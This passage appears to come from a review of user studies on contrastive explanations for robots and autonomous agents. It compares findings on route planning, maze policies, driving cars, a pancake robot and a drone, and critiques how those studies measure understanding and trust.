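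All participants saw the robot's route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw between one and three alternative routes, with an explanation of what the robot would gain and lose by taking each. They could use this information to calculate whether an alternative was better. Suppose an alternative would save five minutes but cause 0.4 more collisions on average, and the participant's price for a collision is $500. The time saved is worth $300 and the extra collisions cost $200, so the robot's route can't be the best one for that participant.

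The analysis covered 99 people with three answers each. The fitted statistical model implies roughly these rates of correct answers for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

The explanations helped people both accept suitable plans and reject unsuitable ones, which a general increase in trust could not have done. The paper states that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but 3.8 is an odds ratio. The probability of being correct was about 1.3 times as high with explanations as without them when the priorities matched, and 1.7 times as high when they differed.

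Confidence also rose, from about 2.8 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. It was almost the same whether or not the robot's priorities matched the participant's, so people without explanations didn't realize they were doing worse on the mismatched robots, most of which they got wrong.

However, participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do on another map. The explanations may have helped mainly by giving them routes to compare, and they could compare routes without learning the robot's priorities. The method could also mislead them if the route that suited them best was not among the alternatives.

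Robots can also have faults unrelated to their priorities. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, put 39 people in a driving simulator and varied how specific the car's explanations were and how accurately it perceived its surroundings. This design can test whether vague explanations keep passengers feeling safe by hiding the car's mistakes. Olson and colleagues asked people to distinguish a normal game-playing agent from one that couldn't see its own ship.

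### Predicting moves in a maze

Narayanan and colleagues asked people to predict the moves of Bob, a player in a maze of 20 × 20 cells. For the contrastive explanations, participants first memorised the policy of another player, Alice. She moves up from the lower half of the maze and down from the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way.

The explanations were decision trees for Bob's whole policy. Every branch of the complete version ended in a move, while some branches of the contrastive version ended in "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant answered eight questions, four with each type of explanation.

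| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of these differences in accuracy was significant. But people answered significantly faster with complete trees of either size than with large contrastive trees. They also rated small complete trees as easier to use than contrastive trees of either size. The contrastive version was not significantly better on any measure, even when it was about half as long.

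Forgetting Alice's policy can't explain much of this, because 98% of participants correctly answered a question about it halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping her policy in mind took extra effort. Someone who reaches "same as Alice" still has to work out what Alice would do, whereas "move left" needs no further thought.

The result is only weak evidence against contrastive explanations. The analysis included only 51 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points. Another 36 had failed the practice questions twice, which suggests that many people would struggle with either kind of tree. The researchers generated Bob's policy at random, so it had no purpose that participants could use to fill in gaps. The tree stayed on the screen during each question, so the study tested how well people could look up an answer rather than what they had learned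 about Bob. A real robot's policy might need hundreds of branches, so leaving out what it shares with a familiar policy could save much more effort.

### Working out what a robot values

Knowing a robot's priorities can help people predict what it will do in situations that no explanation covered. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three simulated cars to drive on a highway. They rewarded all three for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but weighted these rewards differently for each car. Participants watched each car in four situations and judged which of two rewards had more weight for that car.

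The studies tested two kinds of explanation. A video showed, for the next seven steps, the car's actual path beside the path it would have taken after its second-best action. A bar chart split the car's expected reward into its three parts. In the first study, 115 people saw one explanation, both or neither. In the second, 49 people tried the video, the chart and both together.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
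|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| Video of the foil | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. This makes sense because a video of a car moving into the right-hand lane doesn't show whether the car's goal was to change lanes or to be on the right. The chart can distinguish between these goals, and the video shows what the choice led to.

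If the two rewards in each question were the only possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time. Compared with guessing, only the video and chart together clearly helped, although Amitai and colleagues describe each as better than random on its own.

People's opinions were a poor guide to these scores. Those who saw no explanation had the lowest accuracy but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though neither satisfaction nor confidence differed significantly between groups. In the second study, 57% of people ranked the video first and 53% ranked the combination last, although they had done best with the combination. One participant called it too confusing. Participants in that study always saw the combination last, so tiredness may have affected its ranking and practice may have raised its score. The first study didn't have this ordering problem, and its scores were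 almost the same.

### Ratings without a test

Chen and colleagues relied on ratings. Their 100 participants saw routes on three maps of 10 × 10 cells, each with seven versions of the explanation. One version gave no explanation, and three covered a single move: the move alone, the move with the reason that it led to the shortest route, and the move with the reason that it left the most flexible one. The other three covered the whole route:

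- every move, without reasons
- only the moves at critical cells, where the choice of action affected the distance
- the moves at critical cells, with reasons about distance and flexibility

The last version combined everything the researchers had taken from theories of contrastive explanation. They predicted that it would increase understanding, but they report in the detailed results that it didn't. In the abstract, they are more positive and write that the contrastive explanations can improve understanding and trust while reducing mental effort.

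Much of this discrepancy comes from the separate effects of the explanation's parts. Adding a reason to a single move raised people's ratings of their understanding, but leaving out the less important moves lowered them. The combined version made both changes. When people chose between lists of moves without reasons, 58% preferred the complete list and 26% preferred the list of critical moves, even though the omitted moves made no difference to the length of the route.

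The evidence for reduced effort is that people spent less time on the combined explanation than on the full list of moves. They may have found it easier to understand, or they may have given it less thought. Asking them what the robot would do from another cell would have helped to separate these possibilities. Participants also rated whether they trusted the information in the explanation to be correct, which is different from trusting the robot to choose a good route.

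In two other studies of people's opinions, participants also preferred explanations that go beyond a single contrast. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for the agent that crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and asked which better helped them understand its behaviour. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. But the agent's next move was usually obvious on such a simple map, so explaining that move alone added little.

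In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 382 people rated explanations that other participants had written for self-driving cars' actions. They judged purpose-based explanations better than counterfactual ones. For example, they might prefer "it slowed down to let the other car merge" to "it would have kept its speed if the other car had stayed in its lane". The counterfactual explanation may still be more useful for predicting the car, because it states a condition under which the car would act differently.

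### The pancake and the wrong foil

Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. His participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both the pancake robot and the drone significantly more than people who read full explanations. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. People who got no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either group.

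The evidence on understanding was weaker. People rated their own understanding significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six situations (p = 0.04). If the explanations had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 26%.

Everyone also compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. In the first two situations, they preferred the contrastive one. In one of these, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was that it didn't have a mixer, which answers the question most people would ask. The full explanation added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which participants could have guessed.

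In the third situation, one side of a pancake was ready and the robot flipped it with a spatula. These were the reasons in each explanation:

| Reason | Full | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| The first side is ready | yes | no |
| I want to cook pancakes | yes | no |
| I want to make pancakes | yes | no |
| I have a spatula | yes | yes |

The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Both methods require the first side to be ready, so the software left that reason out. But someone watching a robot cook is more likely to wonder why it flipped the pancake now rather than later, and the missing reason would answer that. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff thinks the choice of foil may be why.

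The contrastive explanation also didn't mention the foil. It was just "I did this because I have a spatula," so a reader couldn't tell which question it answered. If the robot had said it used the spatula rather than throwing the pancake, a reader with a different question could at least have noticed the mismatch and asked again.

The fourth situation seems to have had the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there instead of charging because it hadn't reached the station yet. Most people would probably want to know why it didn't go to the rescuer, and only the full explanation mentioned the low battery. People again preferred the full version.

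The full explanation was the more popular one in these two situations. Yet people who had read it were significantly less sure that the machine had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce trust and confidence.

For the drone, mistakes in the text may have contributed to the lower trust. In the last two situations it was delivering supplies, but the full explanations gave its task as guiding a rescuer. The contrastive versions did not include this mistake.

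The pancake robot and the drone behaved sensibly in all six situations, so trusting them was reasonable. The study can't show how the explanations would affect people's trust in a robot that behaved badly. A robot that flipped its pancakes before they were cooked could truthfully give the same reason, that it had a spatula, and people might trust it just as much.

People's general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). Researchers who measure trust should therefore ask about general trust in technology beforehand, as Winikoff did, or they could mistake differences between the groups for effects of the explanations.

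### Assigning responsibility and correcting failures

After a crash, people may care more about who was at fault than about predicting the robot. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) tested explanations for this purpose with 101 people. As Omeiza describes in his thesis, participants studied sequences of pictures of a self-driving car with captions that explained its actions. They then took a quiz on similar pictures without captions. The captions answered one of four questions: what the car was doing, why, why it wasn't doing something else, or what would happen if something changed.

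The scenes included ordinary driving, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. The researchers had the traffic drive on the right and invented some of the road signs so that British participants would not rely on their own driving experience. The quiz tested how well people understood the car's actions and whether they could tell who had broken a traffic rule.

The type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. According to Winikoff, people who had read contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss than those who had read ordinary "why" explanations, but they didn't understand the car significantly better.

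Some of the benefit may come from the extra information in the contrastive captions rather than from the contrast itself. In one example, another car pulls out of a side road and the self-driving car stops. The "what" caption says only that the car stopped to avoid a collision. The contrastive caption adds that the other car came out unexpectedly and that traffic on the side road has to give way, information someone needs to assign blame. To isolate the effect of the contrast, a researcher would have to include the same traffic rule in every caption.

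People may also need to prevent a failure from happening again. *ACTER* (2024) presents software that finds earlier actions an agent could have changed to avoid a failure. Its user study split 60 participants into two groups. One group was told which action to change and what to do instead, and the other was told only which action to change. The researchers concluded that the counterfactual explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. The task required people to follow long chains of events, and an explanation that gives the right correction for one run may not show them how to find the right correction for another.

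### Why the results differ

In these studies, "contrastive" refers to different changes to an explanation. Winikoff removed reasons from a full explanation, which tested whether people do better with less information. Sukkerd and colleagues added alternative routes to a description of the robot's plan, which tested whether people do better with more. Both studies could therefore find a benefit without supporting the same conclusion about contrast.

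Winikoff's result on trust is particularly hard to interpret because the explanations differed in length. In the first pancake situation, the contrastive explanation gave one reason and the full one gave five. People may have trusted the robot more because the explanation was short, whether or not it addressed a foil. A fourth group, given full explanations cut at random to the same length as the contrastive ones, could have tested this. Narayanan and colleagues did compare trees of the same size, and the contrastive version had no advantage. Shorter explanations can also do worse, since Chen and colleagues found that people felt they understood less when the explanation skipped some of the robot's moves.

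Contrastive explanations seem to help most when the task is itself a comparison. Sukkerd and colleagues asked people whether a better route existed and showed them other routes. Predicting Bob's next move in the maze required no comparison, so mentioning Alice only added a step. So an explanation that helps an operator decide whether to overrule a plan may be of little use to a bystander who wants to know where the robot will go next.

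The choice of foil can also determine the result. Sukkerd and colleagues used foils that were better than the robot's plan in at least one respect, so each one revealed something about the robot's priorities. Few people would have thought of Winikoff's pancake foil. Amitai and colleagues used the second-best action as the foil, but at first had trouble finding situations where it made a visible difference. When they chose situations by the gap in value between actions, the car usually returned to its original path after one different action, so the two videos looked almost the same.

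The studies that relied on opinions would have reached different conclusions if they had tested performance. If Amitai and colleagues had measured only preference, they would have recommended the video and dropped the combination that worked best. For the same reason, van der Waa and colleagues' finding that people preferred explanations of whole strategies doesn't show that such explanations work better.

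A study could separate these factors by giving everyone explanations of the same length and varying only whether the foil matches what the person expected. Participants would then predict what good and faulty robots will do in new situations, including some where likely misunderstandings would lead to wrong answers. None of the studies described here did all of this. They used maps, pictures, videos, simulators or written descriptions, so none tested people who had to share a corridor with the robot.
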